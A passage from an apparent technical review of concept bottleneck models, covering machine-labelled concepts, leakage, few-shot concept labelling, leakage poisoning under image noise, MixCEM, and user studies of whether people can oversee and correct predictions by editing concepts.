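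The bird results look much better but are hard to interpret. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* prints the instructions for LLaVA, which name the image's class before asking about each concept. LLaVA could therefore answer from general knowledge of the species, without looking at the picture. If the original labels also describe the species, as they do in the usual version of these data, LLaVA's answers would agree well with them even for hidden body parts. For the faces, the class is the person's gender. If the instructions stated it there too, LLaVA's labels for lipstick or beards may partly reflect gender. This could explain why the bottleneck trained on them had a leakage score of 0.99 out of 1.

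### Good final labels from poor concepts

The study's main finding is that a model can predict the final label well from concept values that match their names poorly. The table gives each model's F1 for the final label, which combines precision and recall, and its average AUROC across concepts, where guessing scores 0.5. The figures come from a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026). The earlier study gives concept scores as low as 0.24 for the same kinds of model, which would be far worse than guessing, but it ranks the models in nearly the same order.

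| Source of concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, ordinary bottleneck | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.97 |
| CLIP, label-free bottleneck | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.45 |
| CLIP, LaBo | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.66 | 0.27 / 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO, guided bottleneck | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.91 |

On the birds, the label-free model identified species almost as well as the ordinary bottleneck, although its concept values fitted their names slightly worse than random numbers would. This is probably because its encoder was built on a network already trained to recognise the 200 species, so the features already held the species information and the concept layer only had to pass it on. LaBo, the only model without such a network, scored 0.27. As in Tapli and colleagues' test of random concept names, the model did not need concepts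 that fit their names to predict labels accurately.

On the shapes, the researchers examined what individual units encoded. They trained a program to predict the true concepts from the units, and measured what share $P_{ij}$ of unit $i$'s usefulness concerned concept $j$. With $k$ concepts, the disentanglement score of a unit is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log_k P_{ij}$$

which is 1 if the unit is useful for predicting only one concept and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them. In the label-free model, the unit called "green object" also responded to lime objects and to green and lime floors and walls. If it were equally informative about those six of the 42 concepts, its score would be 0.52. The label-free model averaged 0.28 and the ordinary bottleneck 0.99. A high score does not show that the names are right, however. A "striped chest" unit that detected only hooked beaks would score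 1.

Neither study corrected any concept values, so we can only infer the effect on control. If a user sets "green object" to present in the label-free model, she also changes a value that the label predictor has learned to treat as evidence about floors and walls. She also faces the earlier problem of what number to enter, because the concept values are similarity scores rather than probabilities.

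### Concepts that are hard to learn from any labels

Concept values can be poor even without machine labels. When Debole and colleagues trained ordinary bottlenecks with the original labels for every training image, the average concept F1 was 0.99 on the shapes, 0.86 on the birds and 0.77 on the faces. People may disagree about face concepts such as "attractive", "big nose" and "oval face", which would leave an encoder with no consistent rule to learn.

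The score was lowest, at 0.65, on about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions. The concepts there are seven types of lesion, and the label is whether the lesion is malignant. Anyone who knows the type also knows the label, so the concept is at least as hard to judge as the label. A doctor who could correct the concept would already know the diagnosis and would gain little from the model's new answer.

### What 340 labelled images can repair

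The follow-up tests a compromise in which people label the concepts in a few images and a program extends those labels to the rest. It does not correct CLIP's answers. It uses only CLIP's internal description $z$ of each image, on the assumption that images with similar descriptions tend to share concepts even where CLIP judges a particular concept badly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby examples and estimates its own uncertainty, then predicts each concept. It measures the similarity of images $a$ and $b$ by

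$$K(z_a, z_b) = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_a - z_b \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

The data determine the scale $\alpha$ and the distance $\rho$. At a distance of $\rho$, a labelled image has 61% of the maximum similarity, and at three times that distance only about 1%. An image far from all labelled ones therefore gets an uncertain prediction. A linear label predictor then trains on the predicted concepts for all training images. This step needs only the images' final labels.

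Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. They also tried replacing CLIP with DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without text. The table shows average concept F1.

| Concept labels used | Shapes | Faces | Birds | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training images, ordinary bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
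| 340 images, ordinary bottleneck | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Machine labels only, best of three models | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 340 images, extended with CLIP | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 340 images, extended with DINOv3 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

A few human labels did better than machine labels on every dataset, and they matched or exceeded full labelling on the birds and the skin lesions. Species recognition probably contributed to the bird result, since the DINOv3 version had a species F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary bottleneck. The more elaborate parts of the method may matter less than the labels. In each round, the program chose the concepts it was least certain about for people to label, but after 340 images this was not consistently better than choosing at random. With DINOv3, a simple linear probe trained on the same number of labelled images did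 as well on the faces and the skin lesions.

The method also made the concept probabilities more reliable. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities depart from observed frequencies. On the bird data, it was 0.02, compared with 0.32 for the fully labelled bottleneck. This could help with corrections, because a user who checks the least certain concept first relies on the model's uncertainty estimates being accurate.

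This saves a lot of labour. Labelling 340 bird images for 112 concepts each takes 38,080 judgements. At the crowdworkers' rate of about 0.7 seconds per concept, that is just over 7 hours of work, compared with about 105 hours for all 4,800 training images. Experts would take longer and cost more. A table of typical attributes for the 200 species would need only 22,400 judgements, but it would again teach the network to recognise species.

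Machine labels were nearly useless for controlling the models on the skin lesions, though they cost almost nothing compared with human labels. The three models trained on them had concept AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57, so a doctor could learn little more from their concept values than from guesses. Using 340 labelled images raised the AUROC to about 0.9. There is a strong case for paying experts to label at least a few hundred images in such specialist tasks.

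A project also needs labelled images for testing. Debole and colleagues could measure concept quality because their test sets of 2,000 to 30,000 images already had concept labels. A hospital with 340 labelled images would have to set some aside for testing or label more.

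## Whether control holds when the images change

Most of the results so far come from test images that resemble the training images. The model makes more mistakes when the images change, as when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine or a birdwatcher takes a picture in poor light. Corrections could be especially useful here, because a person can often still recognise a bone spur in a grainy X-ray that the encoder misreads. But a correction replaces a concept value, so it can repair only errors that come from wrong concept values.

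### What a correct intervention can repair

The simplest failure is a misread concept. Suppose noise obscures a bone spur, so the encoder returns 0.1 instead of 0.9 and the label predictor computes too low a grade. If the radiologist sets the value to 1, the predictor receives the same value it would after a correction on a clean X-ray, and the misreading no longer affects the grade.

A model with a bypass can fail even when its concept values are right, because the bypass value also comes from the image. As an invented example, suppose a model tells species A from species B by the margin

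$$m = 4c + 2z - 2$$

where $c$ is "striped chest", $z$ is a bypass value, and a positive margin means A. On the training images $z$ stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so a bird with $c = 1$ always has a margin of at least 1. A noisy photograph of a striped bird gives $c = 0.2$ and $z = -2$, and the margin is 0.8 − 4 − 2 = −5.2. The user sets $c$ to 1, which raises the margin to −2, and the answer is still B. With $z$ at 0, the corrected margin would be 2 and the answer A.

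The link between the concepts and the label can also change. Suppose a sports clinic starts using a knee model that was trained at an arthritis clinic to add 1 to the grade for swelling. Swelling at the sports clinic comes mostly from injuries, and an injured knee without arthritis should get a grade of 0. If the encoder puts the swelling at 0.2, the predicted grade is 0.2. Entering the true value of 1 raises the predicted grade to 1, so a correct intervention makes the prediction worse. The weight for swelling is wrong for the sports clinic, and correcting it for all images takes labelled examples from that clinic.

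### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested how well bottleneck models perform when a spurious correlation disappears. They cut each bird out of its CUB photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. In the training images, each species appeared in one randomly chosen type of scene. They shuffled the pairings for the test, so black-billed cuckoos, which had always appeared on forest paths, now appeared in coffee shops. The table compares results on this dataset, called TravelingBirds, with results on ordinary bird photographs.

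| Model | Species error, ordinary photographs | Species error, shuffled backgrounds | Concept error, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | Not reported |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The bottleneck models did better than the ordinary network, but they still got almost half of the birds wrong. Their concept errors were about twice as high as on ordinary photographs. An error of 7.2% over 112 concepts means about eight wrong values per picture.

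Koh and colleagues explain the advantage by noting that several species share each concept, so each concept appears with several types of background and is less strongly linked to any one of them. This makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. In training, each type of scene appears with only one species, and all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so the scene still determines every label. An encoder could fit "black wings" perfectly by learning the long list of scenes that go with it. This may be why the concept errors rose.

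Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn that robustness depends on the concepts chosen and the kind of shift. They did not test corrections on these images, so their results don't show how much a person's corrections would help.

### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on changed images in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, which they believe is the first study of this question. They trained models on clean images, then changed up to a tenth of the colour values in each test image to the minimum or maximum (salt-and-pepper noise). A simulated user corrected groups of concepts in random order.

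The table shows species accuracy on the birds with the full list of 112 concepts. It compares a jointly trained plain bottleneck with a post-hoc bottleneck that has a residual connection as a bypass.

| Concept groups corrected | Plain, clean images | Plain, noisy images | With bypass, clean images | With bypass, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 14.4% | 71.8% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 38.3% | 76.3% | 9.8% |
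| 40% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 18.7% |
| 60% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 86.3% | 40.6% |
| All | 98.0% | 98.0% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Noise cut the plain model's accuracy from 71.0% to 14.4%, but correcting every concept brought accuracy to 98.0% on both clean and noisy images. The two figures have to match because the label predictor receives only the 112 concept values, which are the same in both cases. The image no longer affects the answer, so all of the robustness comes from the person's corrections. With majority-vote labels, those corrections also practically identify the species.

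The simulated user also had to make many corrections. To bring the plain model back to the 71% it reached on clean images without help, the user had to correct between 20% and 40% of the 28 groups, or roughly six to eleven per photograph.

With the bypass, full correction gave 88.1% on clean images but only 50.3% on noisy ones. The concept values are again the same in both cases, so the whole 38-point gap comes from the bypass. Without the bypass, the same post-hoc design gave about 84% on both kinds of image.

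Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning. The bypass still carries information from the corrupted image after the user has corrected every concept, and the label predictor was not trained to handle such values. Concept embedding models have the same problem, because a correction only selects one of two vectors that both come from the corrupted image. In a two-dimensional plot of these models' internal values, the clean and noisy photographs formed separate clusters, even after full correction.

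Removing the bypass would eliminate the poisoning, but it would greatly reduce label accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. The next table shows label accuracy on clean images, without corrections, for the shortened concept lists from CUB and Animals with Attributes 2. MixCEM is the researchers' own design.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.4% | 89.3% |
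| Plain bottleneck | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 74.5% | 88.7% |

Designers seem to have to choose between a model that relies on its bypass on clean images and a model that recovers when somebody corrects it on noisy images.

### A minimum standard for corrected predictions

To say how well a model should respond on unfamiliar images, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a criterion called bounded intervenability. Let $S$ be the set of corrected concepts, $c_S$ their true values, and $p_S(y \mid x)$ the probability that the corrected model gives to the right label. The criterion is

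$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\,p_S(y \mid x)\,\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\,P(y \mid c_S)\,\big]$$

The left side is an average over the new images. The right side is what an ideal predictor would achieve on the real data using only the corrected concepts, not the images.

In the earlier example, two of the four equally common species have hooked beaks, so someone who knows only whether the beak is hooked will name the species correctly half the time. Once a user has corrected the beak value, the model should therefore be right at least half the time, however bad the photograph is. If it is right only 30% of the time, the user would do better to guess from the beak value alone.

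This criterion is easy to meet when the user has corrected few concepts. With no corrections and 200 equally common species, an accuracy of 0.5% is enough. In some cases the criterion is impossible to meet, because it is meant to hold for any test distribution. At the sports clinic, the true swelling value is misleading, so a model that learned the arthritis clinic's pattern can fail the criterion however well it handles noise. The criterion makes sense for misread concepts and for a corrupted bypass, as long as the link between concepts and label stays the same.

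In practice nobody knows the ideal guesser's accuracy, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated it with a small network that predicts the label from the true concept labels. In training they hid each concept with a probability of one quarter, by setting it to 0.5, so that the network would learn to predict the label from any subset of them. If the network is less accurate than the ideal guesser, the estimated standard is too low.

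### A bypass that fades when the encoder is unsure

MixCEM (mixture of concept embeddings model) keeps a bypass but weakens it on images that seem unfamiliar. It relies on the observation that the encoder's concept predictions were noticeably less certain on noisy photographs than on clean ones.

For each concept $i$, the model learns two fixed vectors, $\bar{c}_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\bar{c}_i^{-}$ for "absent", which are the same for every image. It also computes two residual vectors, $r_i^{+}(x)$ and $r_i^{-}(x)$, from the image. These residuals are the bypass, and the model scales them by the encoder's certainty before it adds them:

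$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

Here $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted probability that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two results according to $\hat{p}_i$, as a concept embedding model does.

For example, suppose the vectors are single numbers, the fixed value for "present" is 2, and noise has produced a residual of −3. The table shows what the label predictor receives after a user marks the concept as present.

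| Encoder's probability | Entropy | Weight of the residual | Value after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.92 | −0.8 |

At 0.5 the residual vanishes, and the correction has the same effect as in a plain bottleneck. At 0.99 most of the residual gets through.

The user's correction changes the probability only in the mixing step. The weight on the residual has to come from the encoder's original estimate, because the user's value of 1 has zero entropy and would let the whole residual through.

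Besides the usual label and concept errors, MixCEM's training objective includes the label error when the predictor receives only the fixed vectors, selected by the true concept labels. This further safeguard trains the predictor to work without any bypass. The full-correction loss in Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 position paper is similar but keeps the bypass value in place. MixCEM's training also drops residuals at random, and the finished model averages its prediction over 50 random selections of residuals.

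This extra loss seems to be much of the reason that corrections improve accuracy. In an experiment on the shortened bird list, corrections still helped when the researchers set the weight of the concept loss to zero, provided they kept the loss on the fixed vectors. But the encoder's own concept predictions became worse when the concept loss had too little weight. So a model can respond well to the concept values that a person enters even when its own predictions are unreliable.

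### How much MixCEM recovers

On clean images, MixCEM's label accuracy was within about two percentage points of the best concept-based model on all six tasks. On noisy images in the nine-concept animal task, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48 points higher than a concept embedding model's, and up to about 41 points higher than the intervention-aware version's, which receives corrections during training.

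Among the designs that keep their accuracy with incomplete lists, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard on noisy images. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on the celebrity faces, which the researchers attribute to unreliable concept labels in both datasets. With every concept corrected, MixCEM sometimes did better than the estimated ideal guesser, for instance on the animals with nine concepts, so some useful information must have come through its bypass despite the noise.

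The benefit is much smaller without a person's help. With noise in 5% of the colour values and the shortened bird list, MixCEM named 29.69% of species correctly before any correction, compared with 24.08% for a concept embedding model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take such results as a sign that MixCEM is robust even without interventions, which seems generous given that it reached about 75% on clean photographs. With noise above 10%, its advantage before correction disappeared, although it still gained more from corrections than the other models.

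Results were similar when the researchers blurred, rotated or rescaled the test images, or reduced them to a quarter of their size. After full correction on the quarter-size images, MixCEM was up to about 20 points ahead of both kinds of concept embedding model.

In another test, the models trained on handwritten digits and were then tested on digits from photographs of house numbers. They had to judge whether eleven digits added up to more than a quarter of the highest possible total, with five of the digits as concepts. After full correction, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points higher than the concept embedding model's. Much of this gap may not come from the shift, since the researchers had trouble getting concept embedding models to learn the task at all. MixCEM led by only about 3 points over ProbCBM, an earlier model whose concept vectors after a correction are also the same for every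 image.

MixCEM's results on TravelingBirds were mixed. With the shortened concept list and shuffled backgrounds, it did better than the other models before and after corrections, and it beat the intervention-aware model by more than 10 points once all concepts were set to their true values. But with the full list, plain bottlenecks, ProbCBM and a hybrid with unlabelled units were all more accurate than MixCEM before any correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that fixed concept vectors protect against misleading backgrounds because they can carry little information unrelated to the concepts.

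In all these tests, the simulated user can still see a stripe when noise hides it from the encoder. A real user can't correct a concept she can't make out, and the researchers acknowledge that such a concept may continue to poison the prediction. They also note that when the concept list is incomplete, correcting every listed concept does not always restore MixCEM's accuracy to its level on clean images.

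### When the encoder is confident and wrong

MixCEM weakens the bypass only if the encoder is uncertain. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a striped bird and the encoder gives "striped chest" a probability of 0.01. Entropy is the same at 0.01 and 0.99, so the residual keeps 92% of its strength. When the user marks the stripes as present, her correction replaces the wrong probability but lets most of the corrupted residual through, so the label predictor receives −0.8 instead of 2, as in the last row of the example.

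Correcting a mistake is less effective when the encoder made it with high confidence, and the user may not even find the error. A policy that asks about the least certain concept first would put the mistaken concept near the end of the list.

To reduce overconfidence, the researchers use Platt scaling, which rescales the encoder's scores after training so that its probabilities match observed frequencies on the validation images. For example, halving a score that corresponds to a probability of 0.99 lowers the probability to 0.91 and the weight of the residual from 0.92 to 0.56. This helped on noisy images, especially with the shortened bird and animal lists, but slightly worsened results on the faces. It also offers no guarantee on new images, because the frequencies come from validation images that resemble the training set.

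Misleading backgrounds may be harder to handle than noise. Every type of scene in the shuffled test also appears in the training images, so an encoder that has learned to associate saunas with one species may give a confident output when a different species appears in a sauna. This might help explain why MixCEM lost its lead on the full version of TravelingBirds, though Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not test this.

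### Limiting what the bypass can carry

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) describes a different kind of limit. Its models contain a few formulas, called experts, that each compute the label from the concepts. A separate network, the selector, uses the image to pick one formula. Once a user has corrected every concept, the image can affect the label only through this choice. With $M$ formulas, the choice carries at most $\log_2 M$ bits, or about 2.3 bits for five formulas, while a bypass made of many unrestricted numbers has no such limit.

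The selector can still make the wrong choice. One of the tasks shows two handwritten digits with an arithmetic sign between them, and the model has to compute the result. Only the digits are concepts, so the selector has to recognise the sign. If noise leads it to choose addition instead of subtraction, a user who correctly enters 7 and 2 gets 9 instead of 5. She can't fix this by changing a concept value, and the selector is itself a network that is hard to inspect.

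In the milder of two tests, the researchers replaced a tenth of each input with random noise. On tasks with a numerical answer, the best results came from symbolic regression, which searches for short mathematical expressions that fit the data. For pictures of a pendulum, it found that the horizontal position was 8 times the sine of the angle, plus 10. Since this is the true rule, the error fell to almost zero once the angle was right. Among the models whose formulas a person can read in full, mixtures of linear formulas responded best to corrections on photographs.

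The harsher test replaced half of each input with noise. It covered only the four tasks with numerical answers, one of which uses text instead of images. Models that had the true formulas, or had found close approximations, recovered when the simulated user corrected their concepts. LICEM, which generates a new linear formula for every input, did not recover. Its average error was around 100 before any correction, and it still predicted poorly even after every concept was corrected, because the noise had also affected the weights in its formulas.

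These results support the account of leakage poisoning, but they are limited evidence about images from cameras or X-ray machines. To save computation, all the models worked on features that another network had extracted in advance, and the researchers probably added the noise to those features rather than to the images. In the harsher test, they also set the number of formulas to the true number of rules in each task, which someone with real data would not know.

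### What changes at a new hospital

The recoveries reported above are favourable cases, because noise, blur and pasted backgrounds do not change what the concepts imply. A cuckoo pasted onto a photo of a coffee shop still has a cuckoo's beak and tail. Moving a model to another hospital can be harder, because the machine, the patients and the radiologists' grading habits may all change together.

A hospital can find out which part of the model has failed if it has some local X-rays with both concept labels and grades. It can compare the encoder's values with the radiologists' concept labels to see how many concepts the encoder misreads. To check the link between concepts and grade, it can run a label predictor trained on true concept labels from the old site on the true concept labels from the new one. This test uses no images, so a higher error must come from a changed link or from patients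 who are harder to grade.

To test the bypass, a program corrects every concept on X-rays from both sites and compares the grade errors of the complete model with those of the predictor without images. Suppose the predictor without images has an error of 0.30 at the old hospital and 0.32 at the new one, while the complete model's error rises from 0.28 to 0.45. The link between concepts and grades has hardly changed, so most of the rise of 0.17 probably comes from the bypass. The hospital would be better off with the predictor without images whenever a radiologist has checked all the concepts. If both errors had risen by 0.17, a changed link would be the more likely cause. The hospital would then need to refit the label predictor to local grades, but it could keep the encoder if its concept values were still accurate.

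## Whether people can oversee a model through its concepts

In nearly all the experiments so far, a program made the corrections by looking up the right answers in a dataset. For human oversight to work, a person has to notice that something is wrong and be able to correct it, and the correction then has to take effect. Earlier sections dealt mostly with the last step. Whether people notice errors depends on the people as well as the model, so testing it requires studies with people.

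Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, these duties apply to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

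Article 14 does not mention concepts, and a radiologist can also reject a grade from an ordinary network. A concept layer could help her decide when to reject it by showing which findings the grade is based on. It could also let her correct a prediction that she would otherwise have to discard.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested these hopes in two studies with 705 people recruited online. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 decided whether birds in CUB photographs were Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. The researchers expected the email task to be familiar but its concepts, such as "time pressure", to be partly subjective. The sparrow task was unfamiliar, but anyone can check a concept like "striped chest" by looking.

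Each participant received one of four levels of support, assigned at random. The first group had no help, the second saw only the model's label, the third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and the fourth could change those concepts and watch the label update. Everyone classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two.

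The table shows how often participants were right. Bogani and colleagues do not give the figures marked "about", but these can be calculated from the other figures and the fact that the model was wrong on a fifth of the items. Rounding could shift them by up to five percentage points.

| Support | Emails, all | Sparrows, all | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
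| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |
| The same, only people who edited | Not reported | 86% | 91% | 65% |

On the emails, all three kinds of support helped, and none was significantly better than another. On the sparrows, participants who saw concepts did significantly better than those without help, while the label alone made no significant difference. But the difference between 79% accuracy with labels and 83% with editable concepts was not significant. The model alone was right on 80% of the items, only three points below people with editable concepts.

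### Who catches the model's mistakes

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight because people can raise it by agreeing with a model that is usually right. Results on the items the model got wrong are more informative, and these differed between the two tasks.

When the model mislabelled an email, participants who saw only its label still classified the email correctly 55% of the time. Participants who could also see the concepts, but not edit them, did so 68% of the time, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The overall figures imply that both groups were right on about 87% of the emails that the model classified correctly. Seeing the concepts therefore seems to have helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more of the right ones.

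On the sparrows, the gain came from the images that the model classified correctly. On the images it got wrong, people without help seem to have done best, at about 69%, compared with 65% for those who edited concepts. Each participant saw just two such images, and none of the differences between the groups on them was significant. Still, these results give no evidence that the concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes.

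Participants changed wrong concept values more often than right ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones, and in the email study, 22% and 9%. This is encouraging, but at least two thirds of the wrong values in each study stayed unchanged. About a third of the people who could edit never did (30 of 86 in the sparrow study and 31 of 87 in the email study).

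People who edited concepts seem to have benefited on the sparrows. Accuracy was 88% on images where someone changed a concept and 79% on the rest. Excluding people who never edited raised the group's accuracy to 86%, and the improvement over labels only was just barely significant. On the emails, neither comparison showed a benefit.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to edit may simply have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains the whole result, because leaving out the same kind of people in the email study brought no similar improvement. Their argument is reasonable but not strong, because extra effort probably helps more when the concepts are easy to check. Motivated people could therefore have done better than others on the sparrows but not on the emails. A firmer test would randomly assign some people to check every concept.

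Editing had little effect on overall trust in the model. In both studies, however, people who edited agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice, compared with people who had only labels. Bogani and colleagues describe this as a possible loss of trust. It could also reflect good judgement, since the model was wrong on a fifth of the items.

The conditions were also fairly favourable. Participants had only two labels and six concepts to consider. The researchers chose sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the concept labels by hand, because many labels in the original data are unreliable for single images. They also excluded 209 of the 551 people in the sparrow study for failing attention checks or repeatedly leaving the browser tab, so the remaining participants may have been more attentive than users in a busy clinic.

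### Dermatologists and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two smaller studies in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, one with experts. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten photographs from SkinCon showed melanoma or a harmless growth. They had a second opinion from a bottleneck model, which was right on seven of the ten, and could change its 22 concepts with sliders.

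Seven of the twelve participants made a total of 93 changes, but only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. The seven were right in 78.6% of their own diagnoses, compared with 78.0% for the five who changed nothing. With so few people, the study could have detected only a very large benefit, so it is weak evidence for or against one.

Furby and colleagues also found that the experts agreed with the model's diagnosis on 82% of the images where they changed no concepts, but with its original diagnosis on only 66% of the images where they changed some. The researchers conclude that editing helped the experts to trust the model about as much as it deserved, since it was right 70% of the time. The agreement rate alone doesn't show this, because a doctor who rejected three diagnoses in ten at random would also agree 70% of the time. The experts may also have edited the concepts because they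 already disagreed with the diagnosis.

The other study asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. Here, agreement with the model was higher with editing (87%) than without it (77%). However, the 87% counts agreement with any move the model suggested, before or after the edits. Agreement with its first suggestion was 77% both with and without editing. Some players may have edited the concepts until the model suggested the move they already wanted, which would raise agreement without providing any check on the model.

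Seeing the concepts improved the players' moves slightly compared with no explanation, but editing them brought no significant improvement. Only 23 of the 52 players who could edit the concepts did so. In about two thirds of their changes, they set a concept to an in-between value or moved it more than once, so they seem to have been exploring how the model worked rather than simply correcting it. Even when people's changes made the concept values more accurate, the model's answers mostly did not improve.

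Bogani and colleagues criticise the blackjack study for having groups of only 13 people and for using sliders for concepts that are either true or false. They also point out that the dermatology study had no group without concepts, so it can't show what the concepts contributed. These criticisms are fair and apply to the negative findings as well as the positive ones. So far, the best evidence that editing improves people's decisions comes only from the people who chose to edit in one bird task with two species.

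### When the person correcting the model is wrong

People also make mistakes when they correct concepts. *Measuring What Matters* measures their effect in an artificial task where the right answers are known exactly. A program draws robots of two fictional kinds, Glorps and Drents, and a fixed rule based on their body parts determines which kind is more likely. The bottleneck model has seven concepts, including head shape and whether the robot has knees.

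The table shows how often the bottleneck model identified the right kind of robot with each of three simulated correctors. One was always right, one stood in for a human expert with 80% accuracy on every concept, and one was a language model given the picture. An ordinary network identified the right kind 88% of the time.

| Concepts corrected | Perfect corrector | Simulated expert | Language model |
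|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

The expert's first correction helped, but further ones undid part of the gain. This is probably because a correction makes a concept value more reliable only if the person is right more often than the encoder. The encoder recognised knees no better than chance, so an expert with 80% accuracy improved that value considerably. If the encoder is right about antennae 95% of the time, the same expert would make that value less reliable. Someone who reviews every concept can therefore do worse than someone who checks only the doubtful ones.

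The language model also answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but its corrections slightly lowered the accuracy. Its errors were concentrated on the knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers for the knees alone, the gains swapped too. The benefit of correction thus depends on how accurate the corrector is on the concepts that the encoder gets wrong. This may be a problem for human overseers, since a radiologist may also struggle to see a bone spur that the encoder misses in a grainy X-ray.

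An expert can also weaken control by changing the label predictor. In the rule for the robots, knees count against a robot being a Glorp. Someone who saw knees on both kinds of robot might reasonably forbid the model to count them as evidence against Glorps. Under this restriction, training set the weight for knees to zero. The model's accuracy before any corrections improved, because it no longer relied on its values for knees, which were no better than guesses. But correcting every concept now raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight before. A developer who measured accuracy only without corrections would prefer the restricted model, although it gives people much less control.

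Even perfect corrections made a model less accurate when its concept labels came from CLIP. Setting every concept to its true value lowered the accuracy of a label-free bottleneck from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own concept values to yes or no lowered accuracy by a similar amount, although it didn't change the model's answer about any concept. The model had therefore relied on leakage (extra information in the exact concept values), which any correction removes.

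### Letting the model decide when to ask

If people should correct only the concepts they judge better than the model does, a program could learn which ones those are. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) lets each concept predictor leave the answer to a person, and does the same for the final label. The method builds on earlier work called learning to defer.

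Training needs a record of the person's own answers, including the wrong ones. In the ideal objective, a wrong answer costs 1, whether it comes from the model or the person, and asking the person costs an additional amount $\lambda$. If $c$ is the true concept, $m$ the model's answer and $h$ the person's, it pays to ask when

$$\lambda + P(h \neq c \mid x) < P(m \neq c \mid x)$$

Suppose that for a blurred photograph the model would be wrong about the beak 30% of the time and the person 20% of the time. If the penalty for asking the person is 0.05, the model should ask, because 0.20 + 0.05 is less than 0.30. If the penalty is 0.15, the total rises to 0.35, and the model should use its own prediction. The objective is too hard to optimise directly, so the researchers train on a smoother substitute and prove that, under certain conditions, minimising it also minimises the original.

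Deferring to a person helped most when the concept list was incomplete. The CIFAR-10 test used 16 concepts that cannot distinguish a deer from a cat. The simulated person was always right about the concepts, and their final labels came from real human answers. When there was no penalty for asking and the system could defer both concepts and labels, its accuracy was 98.4%. The model chose the label itself for 82% of those images. When the system could defer concepts but not labels, accuracy was 90.7%. A person who can judge the label directly can make up for what the concept list leaves out.

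The bird results are less encouraging for control through concepts. Pugnana and colleagues used the uncertainty that crowdworkers had recorded to simulate a person's wrong answers about concepts, but assumed that the person always knew the species. Letting the system defer concepts to this person worked no better than letting it defer only the species. They attribute this to the simulated person's errors about the concepts. Another reason is probably that someone who always knows the species has little need to correct a concept about the beak.

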